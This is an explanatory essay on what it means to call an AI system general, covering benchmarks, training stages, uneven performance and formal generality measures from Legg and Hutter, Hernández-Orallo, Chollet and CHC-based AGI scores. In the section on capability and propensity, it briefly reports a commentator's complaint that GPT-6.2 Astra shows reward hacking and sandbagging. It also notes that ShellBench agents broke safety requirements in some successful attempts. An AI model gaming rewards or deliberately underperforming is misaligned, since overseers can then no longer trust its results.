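# What generality in AI systems consists of: abilities, training data and prediction

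## What it means to call an AI system general

In artificial intelligence (AI), a narrow system performs one kind of task and a general system performs many kinds. People argue publicly about this distinction because some companies now claim to be at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined goal that usually means a machine with the range of a capable human. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers drew much weaker conclusions from the same test results. Part of the disagreement is over what "general" means.

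AI systems differ in the range of tasks they can do. A chess program takes a position and returns a move. It can beat the best human players, but it cannot play draughts unless a programmer rewrites it. A protein-structure model such as AlphaFold takes a protein's chain of amino acids and returns the shape it folds into. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text and returns text. Since people can put almost any request into words, the same model can summarise a law, debug a program and explain thermodynamics.

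Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists chess engines and protein folders as narrow systems. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also classed protein-structure prediction as narrow in 2023, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with input from over 100 experts, count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and finding the sites where small molecules bind. These sources agree on what the model does but differ on whether to count the tasks it performs as delivered or those it could perform after some adaptation, and on whether a handful of problems in molecular biology makes a wide range.

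### Three senses of "general"

People use "general" to describe at least three properties of an AI system. The first is coverage, which means the system can already do many tasks. The second is adaptability, which means it learns new tasks quickly, from little experience and with little help. The third is a shared ability, which means the system uses one underlying ability for many tasks, much as cooks and lawyers both use reading.

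A system can have one of these properties without the others. A thousand narrow programs behind one menu would together have wide coverage but no adaptability and no shared ability. A machine that could learn any board game in an hour, but nothing else, would be adaptable over a small range. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, a monograph on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, likewise concludes that a large fixed repertoire is weak evidence of adaptability, and that fast learning within one family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth. Definitions of AGI differ in the same way. Some require that a system can do whatever humans can do, while others, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out, require only that it can learn to.

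Large language models clearly have coverage. Kriuk agrees but doubts their adaptability, because a person still has to choose the prompt, the examples and the settings for each new use, so the human "has been moved, not removed". This seems too strict, since a new employee also needs instructions and people don't call the employee narrow for that. *Physical AI* has a more workable rule that counts demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments as part of the effort of adapting. Adaptability then depends on how much of this effort a system needs, which can differ greatly between two systems that end up with the same success rate.

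Whether a shared ability exists is the most contested of the three, and much ordinary talk about "intelligence" assumes that it does. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points to the assumption that success on tests reflects one underlying trait, and proposes evaluating models by their measured performance across many tasks instead. Statisticians have a candidate for the trait, the general factor, which they extract from correlations among test scores. Success on a thousand tasks would be good evidence about the next task if one ability produced it, but it gives no information about the next task if it came from the thousand programs behind a menu.

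### General relative to what

In every one of these senses, generality is relative to a set of tasks, a standard of performance and limits on resources. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this. According to Majumdar, a claim that a system is general has a definite meaning only when the speaker names a family of tasks, the weight of each task (the task distribution), a measure of performance, and limits on resources such as computing power, memory, time and tool use. Without these, the claim is undefined rather than false.

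Popular definitions of generality tend not to list the tasks a system must be able to do. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, with what schooling and tools, or at which tasks. No system could meet the standard "able to solve any problem", because no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop. Anyone who excludes those problems has to say which ones remain, and that list then becomes the definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best on every problem. The theorem averages over all conceivable problems, including patternless ones that nobody will ever face, so it counts against unlimited generality but has little bearing on the claim that a system can do, say, most office work.

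The weight given to each kind of task can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system succeeds at 95 per cent of programming tasks and 40 per cent of household errands, and another succeeds at 70 per cent of both. If four-fifths of the tasks are programming, the first system has the higher average, at 84 per cent. If the tasks are split evenly, its average drops to 67.5 per cent, and the second system scores higher.

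Honestly reported scores on everyday tasks can differ widely between tests, as two from late 2026 show. For the first test, OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people and had about 100 users write tasks and the criteria for judging them. It reported 80 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 49.3 per cent for its GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind the OpenClaw agent software, published the second, ShellBench, with several partners, including Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley. The team derived its 100 tasks from patterns in real, anonymised use of AI, according to Koc (2026) in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. An agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) gets a short request and a cluttered workspace of emails, calendar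 exports, spreadsheets and receipts. Agents with the leading models failed on average to complete about four tasks in ten, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*.

Astra came top in ShellBench, but when testers ran every task three times under identical conditions, it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This is compatible with the 80 per cent from OpenAI, which was grading its own product, because the tasks differ and succeeding in all three runs is a harder standard than an average.

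### Breadth, depth, scores and tendencies

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and depth is how well it does each. The chess program has depth but almost no breadth. Morris and colleagues classify systems by both, measuring depth against human performance. Breadth is hard to measure because task names are a poor unit for counting. *Physical AI* observes that many differently named robot tasks rely on the same grasp and the same motion, while a small change in friction can require quite different control. Text tasks have a similar problem, since ten benchmarks of school mathematics may cover little more breadth than one.

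A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A score on it is evidence about an ability, but it can misrepresent that ability. If the test items were in the training data, a model can score well from memory, and Bengio and colleagues note that most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar abstract puzzle environments, is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which makes it a test of adaptability more than of coverage. Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it with a harness unavailable to rival developers and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral harness. In ShellBench, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness named Pi but fell behind it in Claude Code, Anthropic's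 own harness. These scores describe a model and harness together, so treating them as measures of the model's ability requires a further argument about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

A system's behaviour depends on both its capability, which is what it can do when it is set a task and tries, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do, given what it can do. A locksmith can open the neighbours' doors but may have little propensity to do so. In November 2026, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also complained of reward hacking (earning a high grade by means the designers did not intend) and sandbagging (performing below one's real level).

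This is one writer's impression, and it doesn't settle whether misreading a request is an inability or a tendency. ShellBench has the same ambiguity. About one in ten attempts that produced a correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, and the agents may have failed to detect the hazard or detected it and continued anyway. One way to find out is to repeat the task with an explicit instruction to look for the hazard. If the failure disappears, the agents already had the capability.

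### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how one is made in stages. In the first, data curation, developers collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. They then cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

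In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training "language" has 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. A "sentence" lists the sixteen squares of a scrambled board, then the tile that moves at each step, then the full stop when the puzzle is solved. Predicting the next symbol therefore amounts to predicting the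 next move. The model isn't given the rules, so anything it learns about them comes from imitating solutions. A large model learns French, arithmetic and contract law in the same way, presumably only to the extent that they help it predict the text its developers chose.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers then tune it in post-training. They may train it further on examples of a particular kind of work, and may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when the model runs. This may partly explain why progress is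 uneven, because it is far easier to check a proof or a program than to check whether a reply is tactful.

### Uneven performance

Researchers call AI's uneven performance across tasks "jagged". The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models as highly competent at some tasks and highly error-prone at others. Its central point is that users usually cannot tell from outside which tasks are which, so a model with excellent average performance can still be hard to use well.

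How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. In one ShellBench task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 per cent of cases. Astra, meanwhile, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3. It would be bizarre for one person to produce both results. The 79.5 per cent figure pools several agents, and the testers did not try the companies' own consumer products, so it is weak evidence about any one assistant on sale.

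It is less clear why AI systems fail where they do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces these failures to missing abilities. In its example, Claude Code had tools and feedback in a chess endgame but persisted with a bad strategy, which the paper attributes to a lack of cognitive flexibility and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The paper assumes this link more than it proves it, and acknowledges that a later release may fix this failure. Another possible explanation is training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a study, published before December 2025, in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. The two explanations are compatible, since an ability may be missing because the training data seldom required it.

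What are the components of generality, and are they few or many? How does the choice of training data strengthen some components and leave others weak? If we knew a model's level on each component, could we predict which tasks it would do successfully before running it on any of them?

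## Formal measures of generality

Majumdar argued that a claim of generality is undefined without a specified set of tasks, their weights, a measure of performance and limits on resources. Writing a formula makes most of these choices explicit. Researchers have chosen very differently, so their formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### An average over tasks

The simplest measure is an average score. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard define a model's generality as its expected performance over a task distribution. For a countable set of tasks this is

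G(M) = Σ Q(t) · f(M, t), summed over all tasks t

where f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the weight of that task. The weights add up to 1.

Dhar and colleagues separate this average from two assumptions they find in much AI evaluation. "Stability" is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will keep representing what matters. "Realism" is the assumption that a real trait, intelligence, lies behind the scores. A realist thinks that f(M, t) = g(t, I(M)), where I(M) is a finite list of numbers describing the model and g turns them into a score on each task.

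To show that generality needs neither assumption, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises average performance across all three sports and gets a flexible robot. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for a quantity called "athletic intelligence" and finds that no finite list of numbers can capture the conflicting demands of the three games.

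The argument about the third engineer doesn't work. The definition doesn't limit g, so a single number would be enough. Each robot could have a serial number, and g could be a table of every robot's score in each sport. Realism in this form can never be false. It becomes a substantial claim only if the list is short and g is simple enough to predict scores that nobody has measured yet, and a thought experiment can't settle that. The more modest point still holds, since anyone can compute the average without believing in a trait.

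Q is the weak spot because Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators for a diverse and representative sample of tasks but leave them to choose the distribution it should represent.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to fix the weights once and for all. They start from an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Their measure is

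Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a random string of that length almost certainly has no short description. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another has 1/1,024 of its weight.

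This is Dhar and colleagues' average with 2^(−K(μ)) in place of Q, apart from a constant factor. V includes the reward from the first move onwards, when the agent doesn't yet know which environment it is in, so Υ depends on how well the agent learns as well as on the skill it ends up with.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low value, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations gets a higher value, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

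Environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average.

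*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, a rule for choosing hypotheses, to decide how much each task counts. Running a hospital ward matters far more than a trivial coin game, even though it takes longer to describe.

No program can compute K, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly for any agent. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a test from the definition. One computable substitute for K is Levin's Kt complexity, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language alters K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages. But because K is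 in the exponent, even a ten-bit change can alter an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

### Success against difficulty

Two systems can have the same average score even if they fail on different items. Suppose a test has items with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. System A solves every item below 5 and none above it, while System B solves half of the items at every difficulty. Both average 0.5, but knowing an item's difficulty lets us predict whether A will solve it and doesn't help us predict whether B will.

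Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, designed a metric that picks up this difference. They plot the success rate ψ(h) against the difficulty h and calculate four quantities from the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh (capability, the area under the curve)

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh (the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty)

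S = √(2M − Ψ²) (spread)

Γ = 1/S (generality)

For A, Ψ is 5 and M is 12.5, so S² = 25 − 25 = 0. A's spread is zero and its generality is infinite. For B, Ψ is again 5 but M is 25, so S² = 50 − 25 = 25 and the spread is 5.

Suppose that on each attempt a system succeeds up to some difficulty X, its breaking point, and fails beyond it. Then ψ(h) is the probability that X is greater than h, which statisticians call a survival curve. The area Ψ under any such curve equals the average of X, and 2M equals the average of X², so the squared spread is the variance of the breaking point. A always breaks at 5, while B breaks at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half, which gives B a standard deviation of 5.

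Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derive the same expression differently, by comparing the average difficulty of the solved items with what that average would be for a clean cut-off. They also prove that if the curve falls in the shape of a normal distribution, the spread is that distribution's standard deviation.

To compare tests with different difficulty scales, they convert spread into a normalised generality from −1 to +1. A gets +1 and B gets 0. A system that solved only the items above 5, call it C, would get −1. (The printed formula puts a negative number under a square root for any system more general than B, so they presumably mean the root of its size, with the sign restored afterwards.)

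On letter-series puzzles, two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but were less general by this metric than most of the 48 human participants. The programs solved some hard series that contained such progressions but failed on easy ones that didn't. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 odours had nearly flat curves, like B's, so the number of odours barely predicted whether a rat would succeed.

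Only one of the paper's 13 analyses showed a marked tendency for stronger systems to be more specialised. That analysis covered programs that classify iris flowers, and the tendency disappeared when the researchers measured the difficulty of the flowers in another way. This is mild evidence against a trade-off between strength and generality, but it also shows a weakness in the metric, which depends heavily on the choice of difficulty scale.

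A more basic limit is that spread indicates breadth only if the items are broad. If the items are all chess positions, a chess program that solves every position up to some difficulty and none beyond it has infinite generality on this metric. The metric measures how regular a system's success is within a set of tasks, and someone has to choose that set.

### A faulty version of the spread

Dhar and colleagues adopt this approach too. Having defined generality as an average, they argue that an average alone is inadequate, for the reason that A and B illustrate, and that a good evaluation must also reflect the shape of the curve. But the spread they write down is

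S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the items that the system solves. For a clean cut-off at difficulty H, h̄ is H/2 and the integral comes to H³/12. This grows with H. A system that reliably solves harder items therefore gets a larger spread and, since generality is again 1/S, a lower generality.

The table compares the two formulas on A, B, C and a system D that solves everything from 0 to 10.

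| System | Average score | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: solves everything below 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| B: solves half at every difficulty | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| C: solves everything above 5 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| D: solves everything | 1.0 | 0 | 9.1 |

Under the 2025 formula, the perfect system D is less general than B, which fails half the time at every difficulty level. A and C are equally general, although A solves exactly the easy items and C exactly the hard ones. The 2021 formula has neither defect, because a clean cut-off at any difficulty has a spread of zero.

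Dhar and colleagues say their version follows the 2021 paper, but the two share only the last step, taking the reciprocal of the spread. The error seems to come from treating ψ as a probability density, since this is roughly how one would calculate a density's variance. Dividing by the area under the curve wouldn't fix the formula, because the result for a clean cut-off would be H²/12, which still grows with H. Their case for looking at the whole curve doesn't depend on the faulty formula, which the 2021 spread can replace.

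### Skill-acquisition efficiency

All of these measures start from performance. François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy performance. Given unlimited samples of a video game, a program could store a suitable action for each situation and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It would play superbly and be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills:

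I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. C is a curriculum, a sequence of training situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The inner sum covers only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that reaches θ after only some curricula scores lower.

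All three terms in the fraction compare program lengths, as proportions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the proportion of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives in training. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the proportion of the solution that remains unexplained even with the initial system and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

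Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. A system starts with 20 of them (P = 0.2), receives 30 bits of relevant information in training, and faces a generalisation difficulty (GD) of 0.6. Its fraction is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. A slower learner that needs 60 bits' worth of training, because it fails to absorb much of the information the first time, gets 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the developers instead build 70 bits into the system, only 30 remain to find, so GD can be at most 0.3. Even if the system then needs just 10 bits of training, its fraction is at most 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Built-in knowledge lowers the fraction both by raising P and by reducing the maximum GD.

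Chollet and Legg and Hutter disagree about simplicity. In Chollet's example, a learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it gets the next case wrong, since −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the most compact rule for past cases discards information that future cases may need. This small example doesn't refute Occam's razor, since a different third point could have favoured the short rule, but it shows why he measures how far the solution goes beyond the simplest rule that fits the training data.

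Program length in this sense is Kolmogorov complexity again, so nobody can calculate I exactly either. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

### From the formula to the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of grids, a "before" and an "after", and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The design tries to keep the terms of his formula constant. Giving only a few demonstrations keeps experience small and equal for everyone, and using a new rule in each task keeps the generalisation difficulty high.

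Chollet takes his priors from Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some objects are agents with goals, and that small numbers can be compared and added, along with spatial concepts such as distance, direction, inside and outside. ARC tasks are meant to require no other prior knowledge, and they use no words, learned symbols such as arrows, or familiar games.

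A score on ARC measures efficiency only if these controls hold. They are hard to enforce for a language model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows how much of its training is relevant to the puzzles. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes the Re-ARC generators, programs that can produce new examples of any training task from the first edition on demand. Researchers use them to build better tests, but a developer could also use them to generate the unlimited experience that Chollet wanted to exclude. The software around a model can also contain priors, which is one possible explanation for the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores of September 2026.

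The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as support for Chollet's approach. The finding does show that accuracy alone misses large differences between systems. But the survey compares cost with performance, whereas the denominator in Chollet's formula is an amount of information, with no term for money or computing power. A system could be very expensive to run and still learn from very few examples.

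ARC may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it could end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Charts from Dhar and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since models that do better on ARC aren't necessarily the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. I don't think this is strong evidence against ARC as a measure of learning, because users reward many things besides quick learning, but it is a reason against using ARC scores to predict everyday usefulness.

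Another gap is that ARC measures learning only once, within a single task. *Continual-ARC* proposes a long stream of such tasks to test whether a system still has a skill when a similar problem comes up later, and whether earlier experience helps with unfamiliar problems. For simplicity, Chollet's formula assumes that the system starts afresh on every task, though he says others could extend it.

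### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem states that any two learning or search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. For example, a learner might see the first two of three boxes, each black or white, and guess the colour of the third. There are eight possible colourings. Whatever the learner sees, two of them fit, and they differ only in the third box. A learner that always guesses the colour of the second box is therefore right in four of the eight cases, and so is one that always guesses the opposite colour.

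A learner that assumes nothing about its problems therefore can't beat chance. But if boxes usually come in sets of one colour, the "same" rule easily beats chance. The theorem doesn't show how many real tasks one set of good assumptions might cover.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, uses the theorem as part of an argument against the idea of general intelligence. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and open to assessment. They argue that a definition covering every computable task isn't feasible, both because of the theorem and because a finite supply of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. A definition covering only what humans can do, or only what is economically valuable, is feasible but not general, so they say that calling it general is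 inconsistent. They criticize Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible and Chollet's as inconsistent.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that humans only seem general because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

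Humans can do well at only a tiny part of all possible tasks. "On the Measure of Intelligence" by Chollet gives an example. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet still treats generality as a meaningful goal for AI. He defines it as a matter of degree over a stated scope of tasks, and the scope he chooses is the tasks relevant to humans. The no free lunch theorem, which states that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, doesn't rule out this goal. It assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and Chollet points out that the tasks of our universe, with its particular physical laws, don't fit that assumption. A system whose assumptions suit the problems that actually arise can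 therefore do better than its rivals at many of them.

The energy argument has a similar flaw. It counts the energy needed for each task separately, but learning to read helps with law, cookery and tax returns. The tasks also don't have to matter equally, even if there are infinitely many of them. In Legg and Hutter's sum, the weights shrink so fast that a finite, though possibly enormous, number of environments carries 99 per cent of the total. Every agent has a score on their measure, so the measure isn't infeasible just because no real machine can reach the top score. Its main problem is that nobody can compute it.

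The remaining charge, inconsistency, is mostly about the word "general". If it always means general over some stated set of tasks, a definition based on human tasks is consistent. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because a goal modelled on humans may leave out valuable things that humans can't do. This is a good reason to choose a different set of tasks, but not to give up on generality.

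Their practical case for specialists is stronger. Training on several tasks at once can harm performance when the tasks compete for a model's capacity, and AlphaFold achieved its results by specializing in proteins. They accept that it can also help when the tasks share structure. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the size of the model, so the question has to be settled by experiment rather than by a theorem.

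"Superhuman adaptable intelligence" is a proposed replacement for general intelligence. It means the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. It would be measured by the speed of learning. But this definition still covers a wide range of tasks, and the proposal leaves "useful" undefined. Measuring how fast a system learns useful tasks requires first deciding which tasks those are and how much each one counts.

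## Lists of the abilities that make up general intelligence

One way to choose the tasks is to start from psychology. Researchers list the abilities that people use in many different activities, then test a machine on each. Two prominent lists have ten entries each. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published one in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published the other in March 2026.

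### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The 2025 list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests correlate much more strongly than scores on the rest. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a lot of history, but is only slightly more likely than average to be good at mentally rotating shapes. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a small number of hidden variables that could produce such a pattern. Here it might find one variable that affects vocabulary and history scores and another that affects mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles.

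Psychologists have done this with many collections of tests over more than a century, and CHC theory arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, which a tester measures by reading out digits for the person to repeat. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned about the world). The general factor is at the top. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition and reports that almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one have moved towards it.

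### From human tests to an AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten components taken from CHC's broad abilities. Each component is worth up to 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
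| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
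| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else.

The test is a long set of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can mark by hand using the best evaluations available. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different markers may arrive at different scores. Many points depend on a pass mark. To get the 2 points for science, a model needs the top grade in two of three subjects in the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. For induction, the researchers use two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. A model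 gets 1 point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores and 2 for reaching the 90th, with separate points for puzzles described in words and puzzles shown as pictures. In one memory-storage test, the system reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot in a new session.

When an ability is scored by a pass mark, a model can improve without gaining points. A model gets 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) if its error rate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is below 5 per cent without internet search. There is no partial credit, so a model that cut its error rate from 50 per cent to 6 per cent would gain no points.

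The pass marks also don't describe any ordinary person. For producing ideas quickly, a model has to match a typical well-educated adult, but full marks elsewhere require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices and some multivariable calculus. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats 100 per cent as the human level, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every area they test. That is a higher standard than having a degree, so most graduates would presumably lose points.

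They leave out physical skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. They also leave out economic value, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Their examples are in English and often about American culture. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory CHC domains that the list omits. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from CHC and uses only five domains, but it includes a sensory and motor one on the grounds that higher thought develops from perception and action.

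There seems to be no published score for any 2026 model. In August 2026 the official site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, uses the 2025 figures. Public claims about GPT-6 Astra don't provide a score either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Greg Brockman named a definition, test or threshold when they suggested that AGI had arrived. The 57 per cent is therefore a 2025 model's score, and current systems could score well above it.

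In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, describes the score of 57 per cent as halfway to AGI. He forecasts a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Calling the result "halfway" is risky, because the remaining points may be harder to get than the first 57.

### Combining ten scores into one

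An average score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues are uneasy about this themselves. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

Power means make the penalty for weakness adjustable. Write each component as a fraction s between 0 and 1. Then

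M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a lower p gives more influence to the weakest components. For GPT-5 the fractions are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so M(1) is 0.57. For p = 0.5, we average their square roots to get about 0.70, then square that to get about 0.49. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten fractions. GPT-5's memory storage score is 0, so its geometric mean is 0 whatever the other nine scores are.

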